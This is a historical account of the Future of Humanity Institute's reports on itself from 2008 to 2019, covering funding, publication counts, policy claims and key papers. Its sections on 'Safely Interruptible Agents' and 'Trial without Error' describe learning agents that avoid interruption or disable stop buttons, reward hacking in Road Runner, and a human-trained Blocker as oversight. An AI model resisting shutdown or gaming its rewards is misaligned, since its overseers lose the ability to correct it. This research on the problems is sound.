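# The Future of Humanity Institute's reports on itself, 2008 to 2019

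## The institute and its first reports, 2005 to 2010

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects and the risks that could cut them short. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher with a background in physics, computational neuroscience and logic, founded it in 2005 and, according to his own short biography, directed it until it closed in April 2024. It was originally planned to run for three years. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, though some of its researchers came from computer science, mathematics and economics. On its memorial page, the institute gives its purpose as the study of "big-picture questions for human civilization", with some shelter from ordinary academic pressures.

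James Martin, an expert on digital technologies, provided the money to start FHI. Times Higher Education (2005) reported in July that his endowment would give a new James Martin 21st Century School at Oxford £3 million a year, indefinitely. FHI began that year as part of the school, later renamed the Oxford Martin School. In March 2009 Martin pledged the school another $50 million on the condition that other donors match it, and they did.

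In his speech at the opening of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom named three lines of work: human enhancement (the use of drugs, genes or devices to improve the capacities of healthy people), global catastrophic risks, and better methods for reasoning about very large questions. By 2008, FHI's website for its conference on catastrophic risks presented that subject as one of four linked research programmes. The programme included existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Artificial intelligence was one danger among many and became a separate research area only later. Anders Sandberg, who joined in January 2006, wrote a history of the institute when it closed, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), which he called an epitaph.

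### What FHI published about itself

FHI started reporting on its own work within its first year. Most of the dates below are from Issa Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, which later editors have extended.

| Report | Period covered | Date | Surviving copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bimonthly Progress Report, issues 1 to 3 | 2006 | April, July and October 2006 | Internet Archive, January 2009 |
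| Progress Report, issue 4 | Early 2007 | April 2007 | Internet Archive, December 2008 |
| Achievements Report | November 2005 to July 2007 | 18 July 2007 | Internet Archive, September 2011 |
| Annual report | October 2008 to September 2009 | About September 2009 | Internet Archive, April 2012 |
| Achievements Report | 2008 to 2010 | Probably 2010 | Internet Archive, May 2011 |
| "FHI in 2014", a short note | 2014 | 8 January 2015 | FHI's former website |
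| Quarterly updates | Three months each | From autumn 2016 at the latest | FHI's former website |
| Annual Review 2016 | 2016 | 25 January 2017 | FHI's former website |

The first three bimonthly reports came out three months apart. The fourth followed six months later and dropped "bimonthly" from its title. The later items are easier to find. The Future of Humanity Institute listed its update for July to September 2016 beside the *Annual Review 2016* on its reporting page, and *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* is also available as a guest post on the website of the Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with large-scale risks.

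The record is thinner for the first five years. *Archived Papers*, the collection that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) left online, holds all 26 of its technical reports, which are papers it issued itself instead of sending them to a journal. Only the last, the Final Report of 2024, is about the institute. The early progress, annual and achievements reports are not in the collection. They are now known only through the Internet Archive's captures and the work of people who read the PDFs while FHI still had them on its site.

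No report covers August 2007 to September 2008 in any detail. During that period, FHI held its conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008, and Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the collection Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, in September.

The first Achievements Report ran to at least 77 pages, which was long for a group just over two years old. Rice's page references show that it covered a wide range of subjects. Page 59 has a workshop on methodology, and page 62 has workshops on cognitive enhancement and on whole brain emulation, which means reproducing the working of a particular brain in software. Page 63 has a conference on Bayesian approaches to agreement, or how people who reason by probability should respond to one another's opinions. Page 74 has a workshop on existential risk, due in the autumn of 2007. The budget, which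 readers went back to four years later, is on page 77.

### The Achievements Report for 2008 to 2010

The second Achievements Report is the fullest statement of what FHI thought it had done in its early years. Its figures are known from Kaj Sotala (2011), *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, which summarised the report for LessWrong, a forum on rationality, and quoted some passages in full.

The report's title suggests three calendar years, but FHI wrote in it of a "two-year period". FHI also wrote that Eric Mandelbaum, a philosopher of mind, had been in post for two months, and according to Rice's timeline, he arrived in June 2010. FHI therefore wrote the passage in about August 2010, and the two years began in autumn 2008. On that reading, the first of the two years covers almost the same months as the annual report for 2008 to 2009, so adding the two reports together would count most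 of that year's work twice.

FHI highlighted 22 journal articles and three books, and also counted 34 chapters in academic volumes. It reported 95 invited lectures and conference presentations, about 100 media appearances since January 2009, and 23 groups or events that Bostrom or Sandberg had advised on policy. It had also organised three events.

Only one of the three books in the total was new. Two are the hardcover and paperback of *Human Enhancement*, which Bostrom edited with the Oxford ethicist Julian Savulescu. The third is a paperback of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, a study of how the fact of one's own existence should affect one's reasoning, which first came out in 2002, before FHI existed. *Global Catastrophic Risks* is absent, presumably because it appeared a few weeks before the period covered. A slightly earlier starting date would have raised the number of new books to two.

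Ninety-five talks in two years is nearly one a week. The media list runs from BBC television and *New Scientist* to a Slovenian weekly and Radio Bar-Kulan in Kenya, so journalists in many countries knew to contact FHI. But Carl Shulman, who wrote for the forum and knew FHI's affairs well, commented under Sotala's post that a fair amount of this attention consisted of a quotation on some peripheral issue.

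Sotala's selection from the 23 recipients of policy advice includes the UK Home Office, the office of Singapore's prime minister, the World Economic Forum, the Swedish Institute for Infectious Disease Control and IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. It also includes the insurer If and the trading firm Jane Street Capital, which set policy only for themselves, and help in setting up a research network within the Volkswagen Foundation. The number measures how often outsiders asked for advice, not what Bostrom and Sandberg told them or whether anyone acted on it. REF's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study for the British assessment of university research, likewise describes Bostrom advising government departments and major insurers, but universities write these case studies themselves, to score well.

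For the content of early advice there is at least one good document. On 21 July 2008, the day after the catastrophic risks conference ended, FHI and Oxford's Policy Foresight Programme brought academics and policymakers together for a day. The minutes by Crispin Tickell (2008), in *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*, open with six recommendations, aimed mainly at the British government:

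- fund more research on the worst catastrophes that could happen in the next 10 to 50 years;
- do more abroad to stop the spread of highly enriched uranium;
- plan for several catastrophes at once, and for a breakdown of civil order;
- use two bills then under discussion, on climate and on water and food, to steady the market for investment in adaptation;
- assess risks with prediction markets, structured expert panels and similar forecasting methods, and watch for institutional bias;
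- promote an international process for judging the risks of new biotechnologies.

Some of these are specific enough for a civil servant to use. Bostrom opened the day by summarizing the conference. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, launched at the same time as the two events, includes general artificial intelligence among the dangers it covers, but none of the six recommendations concerns AI.

FHI asked readers to take its size into account, writing that it had been "understaffed for much of this period". Rebecca Roache, a research fellow working on the ethics of enhancement, had been on maternity leave for a year, and Mandelbaum, chosen from more than 170 applicants, had only just arrived. FHI said its research staff had therefore been only Bostrom and Sandberg for half of the two years. This is roughly right, since a year's leave less Mandelbaum's two months is ten months out of 24.

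But the figure of two leaves out a good deal of help. FHI also had research associates, scholars who carried its name but, according to page 4 of its annual report for 2008 to 2009, drew no salary from it. The economist Robin Hanson was paid by George Mason University and the philosopher Toby Ord by an Oxford college, as Shulman explained in the comments; sometimes, he added, money went from the associate's side to FHI. Ord and two others wrote "Probing the Improbable", the second most cited of the 22 articles. Stuart Armstrong wrote a technical report for FHI in 2010, a year before the date Rice gives for his arrival as a research fellow. Thirty-four chapters and 22 articles would be astonishing from two or three people alone, and are still a lot with the associates included.

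It is harder to establish how much of the output concerned AI, because Sotala did not reproduce the full list of articles. The works he names are about cognitive enhancement, improbable risks and observation selection effects, and FHI staff contributed chapters to volumes including handbooks of neuroethics and the philosophy of technology. Two of the three events were on cognitive enhancement and the third was on governing under uncertainty. Of the four technical reports FHI issued between 2008 and 2010, only Armstrong's five-page "Utility Indifference" deals directly with the control of AI. It describes how to build a machine's goals so that it is indifferent to whether certain events happen, which would make some safety precautions easier to apply. The key papers FHI selected for its memorial page include none under "AI Safety" from before 2012 and none under "AI Governance" from before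 2013. By its own later judgement, FHI therefore produced no major paper under either heading in its first five years, although its staff lectured and wrote on neighbouring subjects such as brain emulation.

### Sotala's comparison with the Singularity Institute

Sotala went through the report to decide whether to donate to the Future of Humanity Institute or the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He looked only at concrete outputs and ignored successful fundraising and new hires. The Singularity Institute had no equivalent report, so he pieced its record together from its blog and website.

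He took citation counts from Google Scholar in September 2011, including self-citations, and warned that there had been little time for papers from 2010 to be cited. The 22 articles had 59 citations in total. "Cognitive Enhancement: Methods, Ethics, Regulatory Challenges", by Bostrom and Sandberg, accounted for 39, but a draft had been on Bostrom's website since 2006, which gave it more time to collect citations. "Probing the Improbable" had five, and the other 20 articles had 15 between them, with no more than three each.

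Sotala then added the 2008 "Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap", one of the institute's more influential works, which the Achievements Report had left out. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the 130-page roadmap after the May 2007 workshop to set out which technologies an emulation would need and where the main uncertainties lay. It had 15 citations, three times as many as any of the highlighted articles except the first, and brought the total without "Cognitive Enhancement" to 35. FHI may have omitted it because it came out too early for the two-year period, or because the list was limited to journal articles. The report also counted the same book twice.

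| | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 highlighted articles, 34 chapters | 15 papers |
| Citations of papers | 59, plus 15 for the Roadmap | 1 |
| Talks | 95 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Media appearances | About 100 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Main public work | Media and lectures | Singularity Summits, LessWrong, the Sequences |

FHI was far ahead of the Singularity Institute in academic output, but the Singularity Institute's researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had written the Sequences, about a million words of essays on reasoning. Sotala thought these might outweigh all the papers of both groups, though he saw no way to measure this. LessWrong had drawn over a million visitors by the end of 2010, and both organisations claimed credit for the site. Sotala gave the credit to the Singularity Institute, and Shulman described FHI's part as an endorsement, a link and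 Hanson's writing on the older blog *Overcoming Bias*.

Sotala concluded that FHI's accomplishments "seem a lot more impressive overall" and that the institute might be the better place for his money. His reservation was that FHI was less tightly focused on AI.

Sotala's method favoured FHI because FHI had already counted its own achievements, while he admitted that he lacked the energy to count the Singularity Institute's talks. It also worked against FHI, since he compared three calendar years of the Singularity Institute's activity with what was probably two years of FHI's. Neither distortion is large enough to close a gap of 59 citations to one. But FHI's lead rests on a single article about enhancement, which a donor concerned with existential risk had reason to discount. David Althaus, another reader, made this objection in the comments, pointing out that several of FHI's people did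 not work on existential risk and that Mandelbaum's papers included one on John Locke's answer to a puzzle about whether a blind man who gained his sight could recognise shapes. Shulman described FHI's recent appointments, from the standpoint of existential risk, as "some hits and some misses".

Bostrom had answered the charge in an earlier thread, which Sotala copied into the discussion. He said that private donors gave too little, so "we have to chase academic funding pots", and that the grants required FHI to do some work that mattered less to it. He thought it would be unfortunate if donors then held this work against the institute. His defence is fair, but it also supports the point about the figures, because it means that some of the output in the Achievements Report was work FHI had to do to stay open.

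### How much money FHI had

Sotala wanted to set achievements against resources, and FHI had published no total for these years that he could find. Althaus worked one out from page 23 of the annual report for October 2008 to September 2009. There FHI wrote that about half of its budget came from the Martin School and about half from "a few visionary philanthropists", and it listed the year's gifts:

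| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Largest anonymous donor | £161,308 |
| Bright Horizons Foundation | £46,072 |
| Second anonymous donor | £13,435 |
| Third anonymous donor | £9,392 |
| Smaller gifts together | £780 |
| Total | £230,987 |

If £231,000 was half, the total was about £462,000, or $711,000 at the rate Althaus used. The Singularity Institute had revenue of $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009, so FHI had more money, but the gap was too small to explain the difference in academic output.

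The estimate depends on an approximate figure for the donors' share of the budget. The total would have been £385,000 if that share was 60 per cent and £577,000 if it was 40 per cent. The list of gifts is more reliable, and it shows that FHI depended heavily on one anonymous donor, who supplied 70 per cent of the donations and, on Althaus's estimate, more than a third of the budget.

Althaus then tried, without success, to work out how FHI spent the money. The 2007 Achievements Report put the salary of a research fellow at around £45,000, Bostrom's at around £50,000 and a project officer's at around £20,000. Althaus estimated the total salary bill at roughly £180,000, which is what a director, two fellows and two project officers would cost at those rates. That left some £280,000 unaccounted for. He suggested that perhaps FHI did not spend all its money. In the year from November 2006, it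 had spent only £135,815 of its £263,113 budget.

That last comparison overstates the gap, because the figures come from a report dated 18 July 2007, when the budget year had more than three months left. Spending at an even pace would have reached about £187,000 by then, so FHI was probably about £50,000 behind its budget, rather than the full £127,000 difference between the two figures.

Shulman offered the more ordinary explanation that FHI had to pay the university and the faculty for its premises, perhaps at a high rent, and that both took a cut of many grants. Conferences and workshops were expensive, staff and visitors travelled, and an employer pays pension contributions and payroll taxes on top of salaries. Sotala doubted that money was going unused, since FHI was telling people it would hire more researchers if it could afford them. Althaus conceded that he might have misread the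 tables.

Shulman's list is plausible, and it can be roughly checked against a figure he gave elsewhere in the discussion. He had heard that a two-year postdoctoral post cost FHI about $200,000, including benefits, office space, support and travel, or some £65,000 a year at Althaus's exchange rate. If the salary was £45,000, the other expenses added 44 per cent. Adding the same proportion to the £180,000 gives £260,000 and leaves £200,000 unexplained, which is a large sum for conferences. If the salary was £30,000, the same calculation gives £390,000, which is most of the total. Whether the list explains the total therefore depends on what FHI paid its junior staff in 2009, and on whether the donors' half really was a half.

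## Few reports and a turn to AI, 2011 to 2016

After the Achievements Report for 2008 to 2010, FHI published no long account of its work for about five years. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* reports finding no annual or achievements report for 2011 to 2015. In November 2012 John Maxwell, a member of LessWrong, published "Room for More Funding at the Future of Humanity Institute", a post that drew on his correspondence with FHI staff. He reported that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to run the institute, planned to release a new achievements report "sometime in the next few months" but was working overtime to cover for a missing administrator. No copy has turned up, and Ó hÉigeartaigh probably never finished the report.

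The Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI's) only account of these years is a three-sentence note from January 2015. FHI wrote that in 2014 it had produced more than 20 publications and policy reports, and that over 1,000 media pieces had covered its research. It named Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the highlight of the year and hoped for readers' continued support. There is no list of the publications, so the count cannot be checked.

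The media figure is far higher than the 100 or so appearances in the second Achievements Report, but it counts articles about FHI's research rather than appearances. FHI's figure of about 2,500 for 2016 is different again, because it counts any mention that Google News picked up. Google Scholar gives a steadier measure. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* reproduces a search for the institute's name that found 50 mentions for 2010, 75 for 2012, 113 for 2014 and 177 for 2016. By this measure, academic attention in 2016 was about three and a half times its 2010 level.

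### What the missing reports would have covered

In January 2011 FHI held the Winter Intelligence Conference, which brought together philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers for four days. A second conference, in December 2012, covered the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Stuart Armstrong became a research fellow in 2011, and Daniel Dewey, who worked on long-term AI safety, followed in 2012.

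It is not always clear which of these people a report should have counted. In September 2011 Bostrom also became director of a sister programme at the Oxford Martin School on the impacts of future technology. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists Dewey as an FHI research fellow, but the School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) lists him as a fellow in the sister programme.

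Some of the new work was outside AI safety. From 2013 FHI collaborated with the insurer Amlin on systemic risk. Carl Frey, who joined FHI that year, wrote a widely read study with Michael Osborne on how many jobs computers might take over. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that machines much more intelligent than people could be catastrophic if their makers had not first worked out how to control them.

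Large grants for AI research followed in 2015. In July the Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists $1.5 million, more than a fifth of that money, for Bostrom to set up a centre for AI strategy run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge.

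Two other FHI researchers won project grants in the same round. Owain Evans wanted to improve algorithms that infer people's preferences from their choices. Such algorithms usually assume that people plan perfectly, so they may infer that a procrastinator prefers to delay. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed to model how funders should divide their money between near-term safety problems and those that may arise only with much later systems.

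In September 2015 FHI announced that Bostrom had also won a €2 million Advanced Grant from the European Research Council. At the exchange rates of the time, this and the grant for the centre came to roughly £2.4 million, some of it for Cambridge. In 2016 FHI raised £1.4 million in new pledges. Most of the money for the turn to AI was therefore raised in 2015, a year for which FHI published no report.

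### The Annual Review 2016

FHI resumed regular reporting in the summer of 2016 with an update on April to June. It described two workshops, a report on global catastrophic risks, evidence to two parliaments, a paper with the AI company DeepMind and several hires (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016). The autumn update, on July to September, listed three new papers, four interns and a summer research fellow. FHI reused much of this material in the Annual Review of January 2017, some of it almost word for word, so the review does not independently confirm the updates.

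The review also left out Paul Christiano, an FHI research associate, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper he co-wrote on how poorly designed AI systems could do harm by accident. FHI had mentioned his part in the paper in its summer update.

FHI organised the review around four areas: macrostrategy (research on how present actions affect humanity's long-run future), technical AI safety, AI strategy and biotechnology safety. Human enhancement, which had been prominent in the early reports, no longer had its own heading. Only a few papers that Sandberg had published in bioethics journals remained.

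The Future of Humanity Institute wrote that it had grown by a third, to "around 24 in total", which implies about 18 people a year earlier. The total includes support staff and research associates. The review names seven hires and three departures, a net gain of four, so associates or temporary staff probably account for the other two of the roughly six people added. Of the seven hires, William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves came to set up another institute, Piers Millett worked on biotechnology and Kathryn Mecrow worked on administration. The other three, Miles Brundage, Jan Leike and Carrick Flynn, worked on AI. Leike had moved to DeepMind by the end of the year but stayed on as an associate.

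The £1.4 million is harder to interpret because it is a total of promises, and FHI did not say how many years they covered or what it spent in 2016. The donor Luke Ding, for instance, offered to pay MacAskill's salary for five years, and Greaves's for four if no other money could be found. If the total includes offers like these, much of it was for later years and for people who would soon work elsewhere.

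#### AI safety and AI strategy

FHI and DeepMind researchers met weekly and held a monthly seminar, alternating between Oxford and London. At the latest seminar, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind had presented his work on models of agents, and Evans had led a discussion of a paper from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. FHI claimed "a series of internationally recognized papers" from the collaboration, but only two papers in the review have a DeepMind co-author. Orseau wrote one with Armstrong and the other with Leike and two more colleagues.

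The review describes six technical papers on AI. Leike wrote or co-wrote four of them, including one that won a student prize at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence and another on a long-standing problem in game theory. He joined FHI in the spring or early summer and presented both in June, so he must have done most of the work on them before he arrived. FHI was entitled to list these papers, but they are weak evidence of what its new money had produced.

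FHI counted three academic papers on AI strategy, the study of how states, companies and institutions should handle advanced AI. Two are easy to identify. Bostrom's "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" considers what happens to safety and to competition between developers when they share their work. "Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence", by Bostrom, Flynn and the Yale political scientist Allan Dafoe, sets out what good governance of very advanced AI would have to achieve. Flynn and Dafoe had also started a research group on the global politics of AI, with eleven members and more than thirty volunteers.

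FHI said it had a comparative advantage in this area and would put even more into it in 2017. It was already recruiting an international relations specialist from an American university. The description fits Dafoe, who set up FHI's governance programme the following year.

### "Safely Interruptible Agents"

FHI gave the most prominence to "Safely Interruptible Agents", the paper by Orseau and Armstrong. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Suppose a robot gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside a warehouse than for sorting them inside, but someone has to stop it and carry it in whenever it rains. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors. A more capable machine might learn to disable its stop button. A program could also learn to seek interruptions if they increased its reward.

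Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a period in which someone else chooses the learner's actions. They called a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it behaves as though it will not be interrupted again. Whether it does depends on how it calculates the value of an action.

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate *Q(s, a)* of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. When an action brings reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s′*, the program moves its estimate towards

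*r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)*

where *γ* is a discount on later reward and the maximum is over every action *a′* available next. The formula uses the best next action, whatever the robot really does. If an operator takes over at that point, the robot behaves differently but the calculation stays the same. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible as it stands.

A related method, Sarsa, moves its estimate towards *r + γ · Q(s′, a′)*, where *a′* is the action actually taken next. If the operator forces a poor action, that action's low value lowers the estimate, and the robot learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that the problem is removed by a small change, in which the program uses the action it would have chosen if left alone. They also extended the result to an idealised learner that can cope with a very broad class of environments but is too demanding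 for any real computer to run.

The proofs describe behaviour only in the limit of unlimited experience. The learner must keep exploring, so interruptions cannot be so frequent and certain that it never learns what happens without them. The interruption must also work only by changing the learner's actions. If pressing the button leaves the robot switched off in the rain, earning nothing, Q-learning will learn to avoid that loss like any other.

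In 2017, El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues studied interruptions in groups of learners in "Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning". When someone interrupts one learner, the others may adapt to the change in its behaviour. The researchers found conditions under which learners that observe one another's actions remain safe. Those conditions were not enough for learners that treat the others as part of the environment, which also had to detect interruptions and discard the experience affected by them.

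Orseau and Armstrong's paper showed that, under stated assumptions, some common learning methods give a machine no reason to resist being switched off. Armstrong had worked on this question since his 2010 report "Utility Indifference". The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported over a hundred media articles about the paper, and the BBC described the work as a "kill switch", although Orseau and Armstrong had not built one. Their result is better evidence of FHI's progress in AI safety than the number of articles.

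### The claim about a standing commission

The Annual Review is full of contacts with governments, and they differ greatly in what they show.

| Kind of contact | Examples from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Evidence given | House of Commons Science and Technology Committee; European Parliament's legal affairs committee; response to a White House request for information on AI |
| Meetings held | European Commission staff in Brussels; several Finnish government agencies; visitors from the Singaporean prime minister's office and Japan's trade ministry |
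| Decisions said to have followed | A standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence; some of FHI's "top funding ideas", which FHI did not name |

Only the claim about the commission is specific enough to check. FHI wrote that when the Commons committee recommended the commission, it had drawn on evidence from Cotton-Barratt and the Global Priorities Project, which FHI ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism. FHI added that in January 2017 the government "announced its intention to create this standing commission".

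The first part is largely right. Cotton-Barratt spoke at a hearing on 24 May 2016, and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* quotes him on several subjects, including the need for AI systems whose decisions people can understand. On governance, the committee cited his view that Britain led the world in research on these questions. It then cited a joint submission in which FHI, the Global Priorities Project, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute proposed a commission like Mary Warnock's, which examined the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s.

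The committee noted that the campaign group Future Advocacy had made the same proposal as FHI, and that Nesta, a foundation for innovation, had argued for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" with powers like those of the former Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. Nesta's paper came out in February 2016, a month before the inquiry opened. Its proposal was also closer to what the committee recommended, which was a standing commission at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The Royal Commission had been a permanent body, whereas Warnock's group disbanded after it reported. FHI's evidence was thus one of several influences on the recommendation, and probably not the main one.

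The second part appears to be wrong. The government's reply was published on 16 January 2017, nine days before the review, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2017). According to a May 2018 UK Parliament report on algorithms, by the same committee after an election, the government had replied that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already working on the matter. The report mentions no promise of a commission. The Royal Society (2017) responded the day after the government's reply, welcoming a "signal" that the government would draw on expertise, and did not mention a commission either.

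The two academies had begun their review before the government replied; the Royal Society (2016) had described it the previous October. Their June 2017 report set out principles for data protection, but the committee judged that it did not address algorithms more generally.

The review names only one government decision that FHI linked to its own evidence, and the government does not seem to have made it. FHI may have confused two proposals, since the committee had also called for a Council of Data Ethics earlier in 2016, and the government had agreed to that one. Or someone at FHI may have read a polite reply as a promise.

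In November 2017 the government announced an AI Council led by industry, a government Office for AI to support it, and a £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise on how to govern data and AI. An interim version of the centre followed in April 2018, and that year the Office for AI helped to write the UK Government's *AI in the UK*, a reply to a House of Lords committee. The centre's task was close to the one the Commons committee had in mind for its commission. FHI had publicly argued for something similar and can fairly claim a small part in the debate, but it has no role in the committee's history of how the centre came about.

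### Two plans in the review

FHI also wrote that MacAskill and Greaves would set up an Oxford Institute for Effective Altruism, to bring economists and philosophers together in the academic study of how to do the most good. In the summer update, FHI had called this a "programme" on the philosophical foundations of the subject. It opened as the Global Priorities Institute, with Greaves as its first director. Because the new institute was separate from FHI, MacAskill and Greaves, two of FHI's seven hires in 2016, did little to enlarge FHI itself.

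Toby Ord's paper took much longer to come out. According to the review, he had finished a working draft of "Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb", which compared the making of the bomb with the development of AI, and the paper was forthcoming in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. It was published in 2022 as a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had started at FHI and was by then independent.

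## Quarterly updates and large grants, 2017 to 2019

FHI published an update for each quarter of 2017. In the first three, it listed its main outputs and then described what each researcher had been doing. These descriptions show work long before it was finished. In the spring, for example, FHI wrote that Toby Ord was preparing a book on existential risk and that Eric Drexler, known for his early writing on nanotechnology, was circulating private drafts on AI safety. Drexler's drafts became *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in which he argued that advanced AI would probably arrive as many specialised services rather than as a single general agent. Ord's book, *The Precipice*, was published in March 2020.

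### Money in 2017

In its update on January to March, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported a grant of "roughly £1.7m" from Open Philanthropy. This was two grants, which the institute listed in a separate post as £1,620,452 for general support and £88,922 to hire Piers Millett to lead its work on biosecurity. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates the smaller grant to September 2016, so about 5 per cent of the money was not new that quarter.

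Open Philanthropy's explanation of its larger grant, *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), gives more detail about FHI's finances than any of the four updates. FHI's income and spending were each about £1 million a year. Most of the income came from academic grants, which arrived irregularly. FHI planned to add £1 million of the new money to its unrestricted reserves, which it could spend on anything, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million. It could then offer someone a job without waiting for the result of a grant application, or keep a researcher on between grants. The remaining £620,000 was for new junior staff.

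FHI expected to spend about £1.3 million in 2017. It wrote that its funds and pledged income should last until early 2020 if it made three more hires and then stopped growing. Spending at that rate from April 2017 to the end of January 2020 would total about £3.7 million. The enlarged reserves and the rest of the grant covered about £1.95 million of this, so the forecast relied on roughly £1.7 million from other sources, such as Bostrom's European grant. FHI repeated the spending figure and the date in its next update.

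Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, had been a research fellow at FHI in 2013 and 2014. He knew the institute well but was hardly a detached judge, and FHI's staff reviewed the text before it came out. Open Philanthropy nevertheless published some pointed reservations:

- FHI's junior researchers worked without much attention from anyone senior.
- Much of the institute's most influential work was Bostrom's. He already had funding and gave junior staff little guidance, so extra money might achieve much less than the money before it.
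- FHI had little experience of policy analysis and advocacy.
- Its technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology was "somewhat limited", though recent hires might help.

None of these doubts appears in FHI's own updates.

### Staff and office space

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) announced 50 per cent more office space, to be shared with the proposed Institute for Effective Altruism, which became the Global Priorities Institute. FHI also planned to reorganise its research management and its operations team.

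The growth is less clear from the individual staff changes. Tanya Singh arrived as a temporary administrator and Laura Pomarius as web officer. Kathryn Mecrow, hired only the year before, left for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Sebastian Farquhar left to study for a doctorate at Oxford. In the autumn the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported the departures of two more people from operations, Kyle Scott and Niel Bowerman. Bowerman had been the contact for potential donors.

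FHI named four staff members who left and two who joined over those two quarters. Most of the other newcomers were interns, students or visitors. Allan Dafoe spent a sabbatical year from Yale with the group, and Jade Leung joined the AI strategy team as a doctoral student. FHI gave no staff total in any of the four updates, so they don't show how the number had changed from the 24 people it counted at the end of 2016.

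### When researchers expected human-level AI

FHI's most widely discussed work of 2017 was "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?", a survey by Katja Grace, Owain Evans, Dafoe and two colleagues. In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 of them, or 21 per cent, replied. Grace and her colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as the point at which unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

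The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of this within 45 years and a 10 per cent chance within nine. Other respondents were asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their answers gave a 50 per cent chance only after 122 years. The two dates should be close, because a machine that can do every task can also do every job. The forecasts therefore depended heavily on the wording of the question. FHI warned that such estimates were subjective and "not necessarily accurate forecasts".

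Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in 2022, and the date by which researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence had hardly moved, from about 2061 to 2060. When they surveyed 2,778 researchers a year later, it was 2047. The even-odds date for automating every occupation had moved further in that year, from 2164 to 2116, but was still almost 70 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. The 2017 paper is therefore best read as a record of what a fifth of the invited researchers believed in 2016. FHI reported that Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research, had ranked the paper 16th among the most discussed academic papers of 2017.

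### "Trial without Error"

A program that learns by trial and error usually has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is unacceptable if the mistake is a disaster. Evans and his colleagues addressed this problem in "Trial without Error". Two of them, William Saunders and Girish Sastry, had come to FHI as interns that spring.

In their method, a person watches the program as it learns. Whenever it is about to do something catastrophic, the person blocks the action, substitutes a safe one and gives the program a penalty. The researchers then use these decisions to train a second program, the "Blocker", to recognise the actions the person would have blocked. Once the Blocker is accurate enough, it takes over and the person can leave.

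They tested this on three Atari games, choosing certain moves to count as catastrophes. In Space Invaders, for example, the player must not shoot its own shields. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Space Invaders and Pong, where the forbidden moves were easy to recognise. In Road Runner, the program could earn more points by losing a life and replaying the easy first level. The Blocker made this rarer but did not stop it, because the program kept finding situations that the Blocker misjudged. The researchers estimated that in more complex settings, where disasters are rarer and more varied, a person would have to watch for an impractically long time.

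In 2019 Evans returned to the idea with Zachary Kenton and two others and tested whether such protection carries over to new surroundings. In simple grid worlds, a blocking program helped reduce catastrophes in places the learner had not seen. In CoinRun, a more varied video game, similar methods made no significant difference. However, disagreement among several copies of the learner helped predict a catastrophe a few steps ahead, and a person could use it to decide when to step in.

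FHI had hoped to recruit more people for this kind of work, and the paper partly answers Open Philanthropy's doubts about FHI's skill in machine learning. The paper's negative results are at least as informative as its successes, but FHI gave it only one line among the main outputs in the autumn update.

### Policy work and the Finnish president's speech

FHI's best-documented policy work in 2017 was for the Finnish government. Farquhar and five co-authors reviewed more than a hundred possible ways to reduce existential risk and recommended three: joint planning for extreme pandemics, better governance of geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), and institutions to represent future generations. Sandberg spoke to Finnish officials in the same quarter. By the summer, Farquhar and the Finns were drafting a white paper in three working groups, one on pandemic preparedness.

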